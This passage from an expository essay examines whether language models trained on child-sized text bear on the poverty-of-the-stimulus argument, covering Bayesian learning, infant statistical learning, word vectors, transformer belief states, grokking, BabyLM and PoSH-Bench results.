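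Sometimes the supposed rule is not a rule of the language. An experiment by Gordon seemed to show that children will call a monster that eats mice a "mice-eater" but will not call one that eats rats a "rats-eater". Gordon thought children could not have learned from experience that English allows irregular plurals in such compounds but not regular ones, because compounds with irregular plurals are so rare. Pullum and Scholz reply that English does allow regular plurals in such compounds, as in "securities-dealer" and "forms-reader".

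### What missing evidence can show

The decisive questions have another limitation, which Pullum and Scholz credit Freidin with pointing out. Hearing "Will the man who did read the book leave?" shows a child that this question is grammatical, but not that "Did the man who read the book will leave?" is ungrammatical. If a child thought that speakers could front either auxiliary, no number of correct questions would contradict that belief. It seems that only a correction could show the child the mistake.

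An example with numbers shows why a correction may not be necessary. Someone has a set of whole numbers in mind and names three of them at random: 10, 30 and 60. The set might be the multiples of ten up to 100, of which there are 10, or the even numbers up to 100, of which there are 50. All three examples belong to both sets. But the chance of drawing any particular number is 1/10 from the smaller set and 1/50 from the larger, so each example favours the multiples of ten by 5 to 1. Three examples, if the same number can come up more than once, favour them by

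(1/10)³ / (1/50)³ = 5³ = 125 to 1.

Now suppose the learner starts out thinking the even numbers are 10 times as likely as the multiples of ten, perhaps because people think of them more often. After one example, the odds still favour the even numbers by 2 to 1. After the second, they favour the multiples of ten by 2.5 to 1, and after the third by 12.5 to 1. The prior determines which hypothesis is favoured when there is little evidence, but loses its influence as examples accumulate.

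The learner can infer that 14 is not in the set without being told. Only a fifth of even numbers are multiples of ten, so three even numbers chosen at random would all be multiples of ten only 1 time in 125. The inference depends on how the speaker chose the examples. If the speaker prefers round numbers and would have named 10, 30 and 60 whichever set was meant, the absence of 14 is not evidence against the even numbers, and the odds stay at 10 to 1 in their favor.

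However, the evidence alone would lead the learner to choose too narrow a set. A set containing only 10, 30 and 60 fits even better than the multiples of ten, because each number then has a 1/3 chance of appearing, and the three examples favour this set by about 37 to 1. Yet most people would expect 40 to belong. To reach that conclusion, the learner has to start with a strong enough preference for general rules over lists. Missing evidence can therefore partly replace correction, but only in a learner that already has suitable priors.

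The same reasoning applies to questions. Suppose a child is choosing between the correct grammar and a permissive one in which speakers front either auxiliary equally often. Each decisive question the child hears then doubles the odds in favour of the correct grammar. The 14 in Nina's recordings would multiply the odds by 2¹⁴, or about 16,000, and the four in Adam's by 16. This assumes that the child treats each question as an independent choice by the speaker and understands how it is built, which is a lot to expect of a two-year-old.

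### Learning without correction

Chater and Vitányi generalised this kind of reasoning in 2007. Their ideal learner considers every pattern that a computer program could produce and gives shorter programs a higher prior probability. A grammar that is too permissive assigns some probability to sentences that never occur, so it predicts the real ones less well, and the learner gradually comes to favour a stricter grammar. As the learner hears more, its errors in predicting the language shrink towards zero, although nobody corrects it. This does not contradict Gold's theorem, because their learner hears sentences as often as speakers use them, whereas Gold's must cope with any order an adversary might choose. Clark and Lappin (2013), in *Complexity in Language Acquisition*, argue that arguments from the absence of correction typically neglect the probabilistic nature of learning.

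A nativist can reply that no child is an ideal learner. No computer could carry out the full calculation over all possible programs, and a guarantee about unlimited data does not show that a few million sentences are enough. In a partial answer, Hsu, Chater and Vitányi (2011) prove that for a wide class of languages a learner can recover, from samples alone, the exact process that generates the sentences. They also describe a way to measure how learnable particular features of a language are, which allows predictions about realistic amounts of speech but does not explain how a child would do the computation.

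Pullum and Scholz suggest, more simply, that children may not need correction because they do not overgeneralise. English speakers do not say "Who did they think that was available?" Linguists usually suppose that the child has a broad rule for moving words like "who" and must somehow learn its limits. A child who instead picks up constructions one at a time has no broad rule to limit, and will hear "more than was available" and "things that were available" but never "think that was available". The weakness is that children do produce sentences unlike any they have heard, so a theory of piecemeal learning also has to explain when they generalise.

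### Indirect evidence

Perfors and colleagues reject an assumption shared by both sides of the dispute about Nina's recordings, that a child can learn the rule for questions only from questions that show which rule is correct. Those questions are direct evidence, but a child hears vastly more indirect evidence in related sentences. From "Will the man leave?" and "I saw the man who did read the book", a child could learn that "the man" and "the man who did read the book" are phrases of the same type and can appear in the same places. Replacing the shorter phrase with the longer one in the question gives "Will the man who did read the book leave?"

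To test this idea, they took what adults said to Adam, replaced each word with its part of speech, and removed the ungrammatical and most complicated sentences. This left 21,671 sentences with 2,336 distinct patterns. They scored different grammars by adding the logarithms of two probabilities, the prior, which is higher for grammars with fewer and simpler rules, and the likelihood, which measures how well a grammar predicts the patterns. These are the scores for four of the grammars they wrote by hand, where numbers closer to zero are better.

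| Grammar | Rules | Prior | Likelihood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A list of all the patterns | 2,336 | −67,612 | −18,118 | −85,730 |
| Any word can follow any other | 25 | −257 | −40,108 | −40,365 |
| Best grammar without nested phrases | 169 | −2,083 | −25,696 | −27,779 |
| Best grammar with nested phrases | 120 | −1,567 | −26,111 | −27,678 |

As with the numbers, the list fits best but is rejected because it is so long. The grammar with nested phrases predicts the sentences slightly less well than the next-best grammar, but it is simpler because it describes noun phrases once and reuses that description wherever they occur. The difference of 101 between their totals makes the grammar with nested phrases more than 10⁴³ times as probable. It also allows the correct form of the complex question and not the incorrect one, although the sentences it had to account for included no such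 questions. In a separate comparison, even the first hour of recorded conversation, when Adam was two years and three months old, favoured a grammar with nested phrases.

The result depends on counting each pattern once, however often Adam heard it. When Perfors and colleagues counted every sentence, the grammars without nested phrases scored much higher. They argue that a sensible learner would allow for people often repeating themselves, and under a model that does this, the grammars with nested phrases score higher again. The analysis assumes that children learn this way, which may well be true.

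Nativists have a more basic objection, which is that the study does not explain how a child would work out the parts of speech or find a good grammar among the countless possible ones. Perfors and colleagues also report Berwick and Chomsky's complaint that much recent work on the subject misses the original point. Chomsky's puzzle was why speakers never use word order alone when they relate a question to the corresponding statement. The grammars in the study only determine which sentences are possible and do not relate questions to statements.

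Perfors and colleagues point out that people also use nested structures for family trees and plans, so the learner's innate ability to represent them need not be specific to language. If the analysis is right, the facts about questions are evidence that children have some bias, but give no reason to think that they innately know that grammar works with phrases.

Children could still have that knowledge innately, since evolution may build in things they could otherwise learn. Cain's general reason is that learning takes time and can be dangerous when survival depends on the result. This is a better argument for innate knowledge of solid objects or cliffs than for innate knowledge of grammar, because putting an auxiliary verb in the wrong place doesn't endanger a child.

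## How structure can be extracted from correlations

Perfors and colleagues modelled an ideal learner that chose among grammars people had written for it. To show that experience is enough, an empiricist also needs a mechanism that derives structure from counts of which items occur together. Infants have a simple mechanism of this kind, and language models have more powerful ones.

### Finding words in a stream of syllables

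Speakers do not reliably pause between words, so an infant who hears "prettybaby" has to discover that "pretty" is a word and "tyba" is not. One clue is the transitional probability from one syllable to the next, which is the number of times the pair occurs divided by the number of times its first syllable occurs. It tends to be higher inside a word than across a boundary, because many different words can follow "pretty".

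In *Statistical learning by 8-month-old infants*, Saffran, Aslin and Newport (1996) tested whether infants can use this clue. They played 24 infants two minutes of synthetic speech made of four invented words, including "bidaku", "padoti" and "golabu", in random order and without pauses or stress. The stream had 180 words, about 45 of each. "Da" always followed "bi", so the transitional probability from "bi" to "da" was 1.0. Any of the other three words could follow "bidaku", so "pa" followed "ku" only about 15 times in 45, a probability of 0.33.

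The infants then heard single strings, each repeated for as long as the infant kept looking at a blinking light. They listened for an average of 7.97 seconds to the invented words and 8.85 seconds to new arrangements of the same syllables. A second experiment, with 24 other infants, replaced the new arrangements with strings like "kupado", which joins the end of one word to the start of another. This comparison was harder because the infants had heard these strings too. They listened for 6.77 seconds to words and 7.60 seconds to the strings that crossed a boundary. Infants often attend longer to what is new, so the difference suggests that they had picked out the words.

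The differences are less than a second, but the speech contained no other clue to where the words began. The infants had heard each word about three times as often as each boundary-crossing string, so they might have just counted strings. A follow-up, *Computation of Conditional Probability Statistics by 8-Month-Old Infants*, identified transitional probability as the statistic they use. Kirkham (2002) reports that infants also detect these probabilities in sequences of tones, and that cotton-top tamarin monkeys learned from the same speech sounds. The ability is therefore not specific to language, though it may well be innate. Saffran and colleagues suggest that some early development may depend on innately biased ways of learning statistics rather than on innate knowledge.

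The infants recovered a small piece of real structure, because the experimenters had generated the stream by choosing among four words. But transitional probabilities between neighbouring syllables carry no information about what words mean or how words that never appear next to each other are related.

### Turning counts into a map of words

A different statistic concerns which words occur in the same passages. Raw counts are a poor guide, because "the" occurs with everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

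PMI(x, y) = log₂ [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))].

Suppose that in 10,000 short passages "ski" occurs in 100 and "December" in 200. By chance they would share 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2 passages. If they actually share 8, their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log₂(8/2) = 2. If "August" also occurs in 200 passages but shares only 1 with "ski", their PMI is log₂(1/2) = −1. Suppose "beach" has the opposite pattern, occurring in 100 passages and sharing 8 with "August" and 1 with "December".

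| | December | August |
|---|---|---|
| ski | 2 | −1 |
| beach | −1 | 2 |

Factoring this table means giving each word a short list of numbers, called a vector, so that the entries can be recovered from the vectors. "Ski" and "December" can each have the vector (1.22, 0.71), and "beach" and "August" can each have (−1.22, 0.71). Multiplying the vectors for "ski" and "December" number by number and adding the results gives 1.5 + 0.5 = 2, while "ski" and "August" give −1.5 + 0.5 = −1. The first number separates winter words from summer words, although no one labeled the words by season. It also accounts for most of the table, so it would be the one to keep if each word could have only one number.

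In practice the vectors are much smaller than the table. A table for 25,000 words has 625 million entries, while vectors of 1,000 numbers for the same words contain 25 million numbers in total. The vectors cannot store each entry separately, so they have to capture patterns that many words share. "Ski" and "toboggan" will get similar vectors if they occur with the same other words, even if they never occur together.

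Programs can learn word vectors without building the PMI table. Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that one popular method implicitly factors a shifted version of the table, according to *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026). Landauer and Dumais, who developed an earlier method based on co-occurrence, titled a 1997 paper *A solution to Plato's problem*. The title claims too much, because these methods ignore word order and give "May" the same vector whether it is a month or a verb. But they show that counting word pairs can uncover a variable, such as the season, that nobody put into the counts.

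### When prediction needs a hidden state

An LLM has to predict what comes next, and for some sequences no record of recent symbols is quite enough. A standard example is the even process, which has two hidden states. In state A, it either emits 0 and stays in A or emits 1 and moves to B, each with probability 1/2. In state B, it always emits 1 and returns to A. An observer sees only the symbols, for instance 0110011110. Runs of 1s between 0s always have an even length, because each 1 emitted in A is followed by a 1 emitted in B.

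The cost of a prediction is the same as an LLM's training error, but with a base-2 logarithm, which gives bits. A 50–50 guess costs 1 bit, and a correct prediction made with certainty costs nothing. The process moves to B after half of its steps in A and always comes straight back, so it is in A two thirds of the time. A predictor that tracks the state has an average cost of

2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 = 0.667 bits per symbol.

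A predictor that sees only the last symbol does worse. A third of the symbols are 0s, and after a 0 the process must be in A, so the next symbol costs 1 bit. After a 1 it is equally likely to be in A or B, since the 1 could be the first or the second of a pair. The next symbol is then 0 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 3/4, which costs

1/4 × 2 + 3/4 × 0.415 = 0.811 bits.

The overall average is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0.811 = 0.874 bits. Longer windows help, but with diminishing returns.

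| What the predictor uses | Bits per symbol |
|---|---|
| Only how common each symbol is | 0.918 |
| The last symbol | 0.874 |
| The last two symbols | 0.792 |
| The last ten symbols | 0.675 |
| The hidden state | 0.667 |

A window containing only 1s fails because it doesn't show whether the length of the current run is odd or even. *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* gives the same optimum of 2/3 of a bit and explains that no source with a fixed window of memory can generate the process. Past a certain point, a predictor can improve only by tracking the hidden state, which is whether the current run is odd or even. Tracking that state is enough for the best possible prediction, while a table of ten-symbol windows can have hundreds of rows and still fall short.

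This is the best argument that learning to predict can produce structure, but the structure is limited. A person could produce the same sequences by flipping a coin and writing 0 for tails and 11 for heads. No predictor could distinguish this person from a machine with two internal states, or determine what would happen if someone tampered with either. In general, many mechanisms can generate the same sequences. They share a smallest set of states for optimal prediction, which *Shannon Entropy Rate of Hidden Markov Processes* (2020) calls the ε-machine. Training a learner to predict rewards it for finding those states, but, as with the barometer, they may not be the causes.

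### Belief states inside transformers

A predictor often cannot be sure of the hidden state, so it assigns a probability to each possible state. Before it sees any output from the even process, it should give state A a probability of 2/3. If the first symbol is 1, this probability falls to 1/2, and a second 1 brings it back to 2/3. It keeps alternating until a 0 shows that the process is certainly in A. After that, each further 1 switches the probability of A between 1 and 0. A belief state is the set of probabilities assigned to the hidden states, given everything seen so far. With two hidden states, the possible belief states lie on a line segment, and with three they lie in a triangle.

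Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers to predict the output of such processes, then looked for these shapes in them. One process had three hidden states, and its belief states form a fractal in the triangle. For each input, they recorded the network's activations (the numbers it computes internally) and fitted a probe, a simple formula for estimating the belief state from 64 of these numbers. The probe's estimates formed the fractal. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs and refitted the probe, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the probe had not produced the pattern by itself.

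A second process emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. In this process, different belief states can imply the same probabilities for the next symbol but different probabilities for later ones. Distances between belief states explained 95 per cent of the variation in distances between the network's representations of them, while distances between next-symbol predictions explained only 31 per cent. The network had therefore kept information that does not affect the next symbol, which is useful because it will have to predict the later symbols in turn.

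These processes had only three to five hidden states and two or three symbols, and the study did not test whether the networks used the belief states to make predictions. Good prediction also does not require this layout. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-set weights that solves the three-bit task perfectly without representing its belief states in a form that a linear probe can read.

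More recent work uses more realistic conditions. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) trained networks on the merged output of five processes running side by side. The merged stream used 432 different tokens, none of which revealed that there were five processes. Tracking every combination of hidden states would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes 10. After training, about 10 dimensions accounted for nearly all the variation in the networks' activations. Even when separate tracking lost some accuracy, the networks adopted it early in training and only later added dimensions. The networks therefore have an inductive bias towards dividing the world into parts, and this bias is not specific to language. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the approach to pairs of interacting agents and again finds separate representations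 of each agent's hidden state.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee et al., 2026) tested six open LLMs that had already been trained. Each was given sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden-state processes and had to infer the processes from the prompt alone. Probes recovered the belief states from the models' activations with a best R² of between 0.83 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect. Substituting an unrelated belief state in the activations made predictions much worse, which is evidence that the models use their belief states to predict. But Balcells and colleagues had selected processes that the models could predict well, and the predictions were less impressive than the probe results. Qwen3.5-9B's predictions were typically about as accurate as those of a predictor that sees only the last three to five letters.

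Ordinary text is a harder case because nobody knows its hidden states. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched pretrained models for triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents. It warns that such shapes can also appear when several features cover different parts of one variable, without encoding any mixture of probabilities. Only one candidate passed both a prediction test and an intervention test. There is therefore good evidence that language models track the hidden states of artificial processes, but only slight evidence so far that they do the same for ordinary language.

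### From memorised sums to rotating angles

A network can also memorise answers first and later replace them with a rule. Addition modulo 113 works like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Small transformers trained on some of these sums at first memorise them and fail on the rest. Much later in training, they begin to get the unseen sums right, a change researchers call grokking.

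Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how the trained network adds. It turns each number into an angle. On an ordinary clock, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which points in the same direction as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock, the right answer. The network represents an angle by its sine and cosine, which are waves, and combines two angles with identities such as

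cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

The network can then score each possible answer *c* by cos(a + b − c), which is highest, at 1, when *c* is correct. But on a clock with 113 hours, the neighbouring answers are only 3.2 degrees away and score 0.998. The network separates them more clearly by using several frequencies, which amounts to multiplying all the angles by different whole numbers. If the multiplier is 40, a neighbouring answer is 127 degrees away and scores −0.61, so when the network adds up the scores, the correct answer has a clearly higher total.

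Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by removing frequencies from the network and measuring the effect. They also found that the change was less sudden than it looked. The network first memorised answers, then gradually built the circuit for rotation, and finally removed the memorised answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the network has the general method before its scores on unseen sums jump, but interference from the memorised answers masks it.

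The network learned a rule that nobody had programmed, after it had already fitted the training sums by memorising the answers. Fitting the data therefore cannot fully explain why it learned the rule. The usual suggestion is that training also penalises large weights, and that the rule needs smaller weights than memorising the answers does.

Later work has both generalized and complicated the result. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings can lead networks to learn different mechanisms for the same task, and proposes a single abstract algorithm that would cover them. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains why waves emerge from random weights in two-layer networks with a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which some parts of a network have a head start because of their random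 initial weights.

### Do the counts explain the structure away?

In LLMs, the representations of the months form a circle. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) attribute the circle to how often pairs of months occur together. This explanation does not require the models to have worked out how the calendar goes round.

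In a simplified example, the PMI of two season words depends only on how far apart the seasons are. It is 1 for a season with itself, 0 for neighbours and −1 for opposites. One way to factor this table is to give winter the vector (1, 0), spring (0, 1), summer (−1, 0) and autumn (0, −1). The dot product of winter and summer is then −1, and that of winter and spring is 0, as in the table. These four vectors are evenly spaced points on a circle. Karkada and colleagues prove that for any evenly spaced cycle of words, if co-occurrence depends only on the distance between words, the coordinates are sines and cosines.

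Counts from real text come close to meeting this condition. In 17 million words of Wikipedia, Storan and colleagues found that the interval between two months accounts for 87 per cent of the variation in a normalised measure of their co-occurrence. In the resulting word vectors, the median angle between successive months was 31 degrees, compared with 30 degrees for months evenly spaced around a circle.

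Karkada and colleagues also explain the map-like layout of places. They assumed that how often two US states appear together in text depends only on the distance between them, and calculated the main patterns that the states' vectors should form across the map. Word vectors and LLM representations show similar patterns. A linear probe can therefore read off approximate latitudes and longitudes, but its success does not by itself show that a model contains anything beyond the effects of pairwise counts. Storan and colleagues extended the theory to musical chords and the night sky. Four astronomy books were enough to place stars and other objects on a sphere in positions that loosely matched their true ones.

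Word vectors also place the months in a circle, and they come from a method that only registers pairs of words, so the circle is not a sign of sophisticated reasoning. The structure is still real. When Karkada and colleagues deleted every co-occurrence of two months from the Wikipedia counts, the months still formed a circle in the right order, because thousands of other words vary with the season. "Ski" occurs more with "December", and "beach" with "August", so the season affects counts throughout the table. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order of the months, whereas number words such as "one" and "two" were not.

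The counts have their symmetry because the year is a cycle and people write about what happens in it. Structure here means a variable that helped to generate the text, and factoring the counts recovers such a variable. So the theory explains how the structure arises without implying that it isn't real.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) supports this with an experiment that creates the hidden variable on purpose. While an LLM wrote ordinary-looking text, Jerpelea nudged its activations at each token in one of eight unrelated directions. The directions were assigned places on a ring, and a random process chose among them by moving only between neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer on the text. A probe of the transformer's activations identified the current direction 58 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing and 76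 per cent for an ideal observer with full information. The transformer also represented the eight directions in the order of the ring, which fitted its activations better than any of the 2,519 other possible orders. In a control experiment where the process could jump to any direction, the ring order fitted no better than most others.

Jerpelea's first analysis would have been misleading, because just after a change the activations still carry traces of the previous direction. That direction is always a neighbour on the ring, so averaging the activations can produce a ring that the network has not learned. The comparison of orders avoids this by using only text from before the first change. The ring was then much fainter and accounted for 38 per cent of the variation between the eight directions.

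To work out which month comes five after November, a system that arranges the months in a circle also needs a procedure for moving five steps round it. Word vectors can contain the circle but not the procedure, while the modular-addition network has both. Finding a circle in an LLM therefore leaves open whether the model computes with it, and researchers have to test this by intervening on the activations.

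### When a shortcut fits just as well

Training a network to predict favors learning structure only if the data include cases that simpler methods get wrong. Suppose a network trains on ten-symbol sequences from the even process that always start with 0. A table of what follows each of the 142 possible openings of one to nine symbols predicts these sequences as well as tracking the hidden state does, so further training on them would not make either method more accurate than the other. But the table is useless for most sequences of twenty symbols, whereas tracking the hidden state works for sequences of any length.

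Longer training sequences would rule out the table, but not every shortcut. A predictor that uses only the last ten symbols comes within 0.008 bits of the optimum, so finding the hidden state would improve it very little. Similarly, a rule of thumb that holds in almost every sentence lowers the error nearly as much as the real rule, and a network may find it sooner.

The two rules for English questions are another example, because they produce the same question from every sentence with only one auxiliary. To find out which rule a learner has adopted, an experimenter has to test the learner on sentences where the rules produce different questions, and make sure its training data did not already contain the answers.

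## Grammar as a test case: what language models learn from text

Crain and Nakayama gave this kind of test to children in 1987, in an experiment that Legate and Yang cite. They asked the children to put questions to a doll, with prompts such as "Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy". No child gave the first-auxiliary version, "Is the boy who watching Mickey Mouse is happy?", but many of their questions were wrong in other ways. According to figures cited by Yang and colleagues, children up to about four and a half got 38 per cent right, and older ones 80 per cent. A typical mistake was "Is the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy?" Because both auxiliaries are "is", we can't tell from this question which one the child meant to move.

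Children take years to master these questions. Researchers can give a language model a similar test and control every word of its training text.

### Whether text can teach grammar at all

The cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi argued in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2023) that LLMs undermine the case for innate grammar because they write fluently without any built-in grammar.

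Roni Katzir replied that LLMs are poor theories of what people know about language. Lan, Chemla and Katzir give an example in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*. People in a hurry sometimes say "The keys to the cabinet is", but they do this less when they have time to think, so the mistake is a slip and not part of their grammar. A model that gives "is" a high probability there has no separate knowledge of the rule. Kodner, Payne and Heinz, in another reply from 2023, objected that people learn a language from several orders of magnitude less data than LLMs. They thought LLMs showed little promise of explaining how children manage this, which was the mystery Chomsky had originally pointed to.

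Piantadosi and his critics were partly arguing about different claims. One is that a learner without innate grammar can in principle learn grammar from enough text. The other is that such a learner can do so from the amount of language a child hears, and only this claim conflicts with the argument from poverty of the stimulus.

There is now good evidence that grammar is learnable in principle. GPT-5.4 scored over 90 per cent on all nine types of sentence in a test that Yang and colleagues built from the nativists' favourite examples. *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (Johnsen, 2025) had GPT-4 rate sentences from 1 to 5, and it rated English questions with an auxiliary inside the subject as a linguist would. These models were probably trained on linguistics textbooks that discuss such sentences, although Johnsen varied the wording to avoid the standard examples. Their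 training also went beyond predicting text.

### Training on a child's share of words

Estimates of how many words a child hears by the age of five range from about 6 million to 60 million. Since 2023, the BabyLM Challenge has invited researchers to train models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. Its main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 minimal pairs, each made up of a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence that differ in a single respect. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

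*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviews the challenge's best models and several related studies. The highest BLiMP scores were 81 per cent for models trained on 10 million words and 86 per cent for those trained on 100 million. Individual adults score close to 90 per cent, and the combined judgements of 20 adults score 96. GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, achieved both of the top model scores. It learns to fill in blanks as well as to predict the next word. The 2025 winners did not beat it on this test. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces a new track in the 2026 challenge for models of English, Dutch and Chinese.

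These models train on about as many words as a child hears, but little else about their training resembles childhood. A third of GPT-BERT's text came from educational web pages and another third from machine-written textbooks and stories. Only about 19 per cent was transcribed speech. The rules now allow models ten passes through their text. Ten passes through 100 million words come to a billion words, and a child who hears 11 million words a year would take about 90 years to hear that many. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports a strong correlation between how much computation entrants used and how well their models did.

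Training on more childlike text has not reliably helped models learn grammar. In one study that Bazin and colleagues review, models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children scored the same on BLiMP as models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. They infer that children and LLMs learn in computationally different ways. But the two kinds of text may simply be about equally informative for the fairly common constructions BLiMP tests.

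A model can also do well on minimal pairs without learning the right kind of rule. Another BabyLM test gives the model examples that fit both a grammatical rule, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", and a surface rule, such as whether "the" comes before "a", then checks which rule it applies to new sentences. In the first challenge, most models followed the surface rule, and the winner in the 100-million-word track showed only a weak preference for the grammatical one. Bazin and colleagues also cite an experiment by Yedetore and others, who trained networks on speech to children and found that they did not follow the main-clause rule when turning statements into questions.

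### PoSH-Bench

Linguists who argue from the poverty of the stimulus usually cite rare constructions, which a broad test like BLiMP mostly misses. Yang and colleagues therefore built PoSH-Bench, which covers four phenomena. In each of these examples, the first sentence is grammatical and the second is not.

- Question formation: "Will the man who the boy did see leave?" and "Did the man who the boy see will leave?"
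- Islands, which are phrases that a question word cannot move out of: "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" and "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?"
- Binding, which determines whom a word like "herself" can refer to: "The boy said the girl likes herself" and "The boy said the girl likes himself".
- "Wanna": "When do you wanna laugh?" and "Who do you wanna laugh?"

The benchmark divides these into nine subcategories with 500 minimal pairs each, all made from common words. Yang and colleagues assembled training sets of 10, 30 and 50 million English words, about three quarters transcribed speech and the rest simple written texts. They removed direct evidence for the phenomena, such as questions that distinguish the two auxiliary rules, so that a model could learn only from related sentences. They also trained models on 100 million words, but left that text unfiltered because it is more than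 a young child hears.

The table shows the percentage of pairs that small transformers got right, averaged over three training runs. It also includes a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from counts of what followed the previous four words.

| | 5-gram, 10M words | Transformer, 10M | 30M | 50M | 100M, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 58.3 | 68.2 | 72.0 | 72.2 | 81.5 |
| Question formation | 60.7 | 55.7 | 54.7 | 53.8 | 51.9 |
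| Binding | 45.3 | 52.8 | 57.6 | 65.1 | 73.1 |
| "Wanna" | 77.4 | 77.7 | 70.1 | 84.9 | 92.1 |

Trained on 10 million words, the transformers scored above chance on all four phenomena, though on binding they got only 52.8% of pairs right, where chance is 50%. More text helped with islands and binding but not with questions. At 100 million words, the score for questions was statistically indistinguishable from chance, even though that text included the decisive sentences.

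The 5-gram model's results make the good scores harder to interpret. The model cannot represent a phrase longer than a few words, yet when both were trained on 10 million words, it matched the transformer on "wanna" and beat it on questions, so it must have used local word combinations. "Who do you wanna laugh?" is odd partly because "who" and "laugh" rarely go together like this, and a model can learn that without learning any restriction on "wanna". A score of 55.7 per cent on questions is therefore not evidence that the transformer learned the main-clause rule.

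The transformers clearly did better than the 5-gram model on islands and binding, and their lead on binding grew with more text. But a shortcut might also explain the binding result. In the binding examples that Yang and colleagues give, a learner would always be right if it matched "himself" or "herself" to the nearest noun before it. This works even for "The boy said the girl's dad likes himself", where the nearest noun is "dad".

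Yang and colleagues also trained models on the same amount of text with the direct evidence put back at its natural rate. Surprisingly, this made no consistent difference. With 10 million words, transformers scored 55.0 per cent on questions when trained with the decisive sentences and 55.7 per cent when trained without them. Pullum and Scholz disagreed with Legate and Yang about how many such sentences children hear, but the number seems hardly to matter for these models. However, the models didn't master the rule in either case, so the result doesn't show whether the same sentences would help a child who was closer to mastering it.

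The kind of text mattered more for "wanna", which is rare in writing. Transformers trained on 10 million words of Wikipedia scored 25.6 per cent on it. GPT-2, an older model trained on 40 gigabytes of mostly written text, scored 95.1 per cent on islands and 78.7 per cent on questions, but 43.6 per cent on "wanna".

Children become reliable much sooner than the transformers. They scored 57.5 per cent on binding at about four, not far from the small transformers, but 89.4 per cent soon after turning six. The transformers were still at 73.1 per cent after 100 million words. Exact comparisons would be misleading, because the children in these studies spoke or acted out sentences while the models compared probabilities. For example, the younger children's 38 per cent on questions is not below chance, because they had to compose the whole question.

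### Building in a bias

If the models lack a bias that children have, adding it should help them. Yang and colleagues tested three biases in transformers trained on 10 million words.

One was a weak preference for nested structure. The model trained first on strings of matching brackets, which contain no words, and only then on English. Another was a much stronger push towards grammar. A separate program worked out how the words in each training sentence depended on each other, and training steered the model's attention towards words that were close in that structure.

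The last imitated a young child's limited memory by reducing the attention paid to distant words. The penalty was 0.6ᵗ times the distance, where *t* is the number of the pass through the text, so it shrank with each pass. On the first pass, the penalty for a token ten places back is 6, which multiplies its weight by e⁻⁶, or about 0.002. By the tenth pass, the penalty is only 0.06, and the token keeps 94 per cent of its weight. The model therefore began with short stretches of text and gradually used longer ones.

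Steering attention by grammar gave the best results on BLiMP and two other broad tests, followed by the memory limit. On PoSH-Bench the differences were smaller and less consistent. Steering attention helped with questions and binding but not islands, where brackets combined with the memory limit worked best. So improving general grammar did not reliably improve performance on the phenomena that nativists cite. Yang and colleagues note, though, that other ways of building in each bias might have worked better.

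McCoy and Griffiths used a more thorough method in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2025). A Bayesian model with a suitable prior can learn a pattern from a few examples, but the calculations become unmanageable with real text. A neural network can handle real text but usually needs a lot of it. They combined the two by writing a prior over simple artificial languages and transferring it to a network, using many languages drawn from that prior. For each language, the network was trained on a few strings, and the program then adjusted the network's starting weights so that it would have learned that language better.

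McCoy and Griffiths's network could learn artificial languages from few examples, as a Bayesian model does, and then learn aspects of English grammar from ordinary sentences. Its prior was soft, meaning that further training could override it. This shows that an innate bias can be a set of starting weights that makes some patterns easier to learn, rather than a set of explicit rules. But the researchers chose the prior, so their result does not show where a child would get one or whether the child's is specific to language.

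### Why both sides can cite the same scores

An empiricist can point out that the transformers in PoSH-Bench scored above chance on every phenomenon, despite having no built-in grammar, no direct evidence and only 10 million words of training text. A nativist can answer that children eventually get these constructions right almost every time, while the models do not, and that training on ten times as much text made no difference to the models' performance on questions.

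Both are right about the scores. Scores above chance show that the text contains some relevant information and that the model can use it, which counts against the claim that the input is useless without innate grammar. But children reliably settle on the correct rule, and models that score 52.8 or even 73.1 per cent don't explain how. If these models are the best evidence, the empiricist has not yet shown that a general-purpose learner can do what a child does with a child's input.

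Nativists haven't shown that what the models lack is innate grammar either. Children also hear tone of voice, see what people are talking about and want things from them, none of which is in a transcript. Or they may have a better general method of learning from small amounts of data. Bazin and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about the whole field. They say the claim that LLMs refute the argument "does not follow" from the results, but the models' failures don't prove that innate grammar is necessary either.

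### Gaps that depend on other gaps

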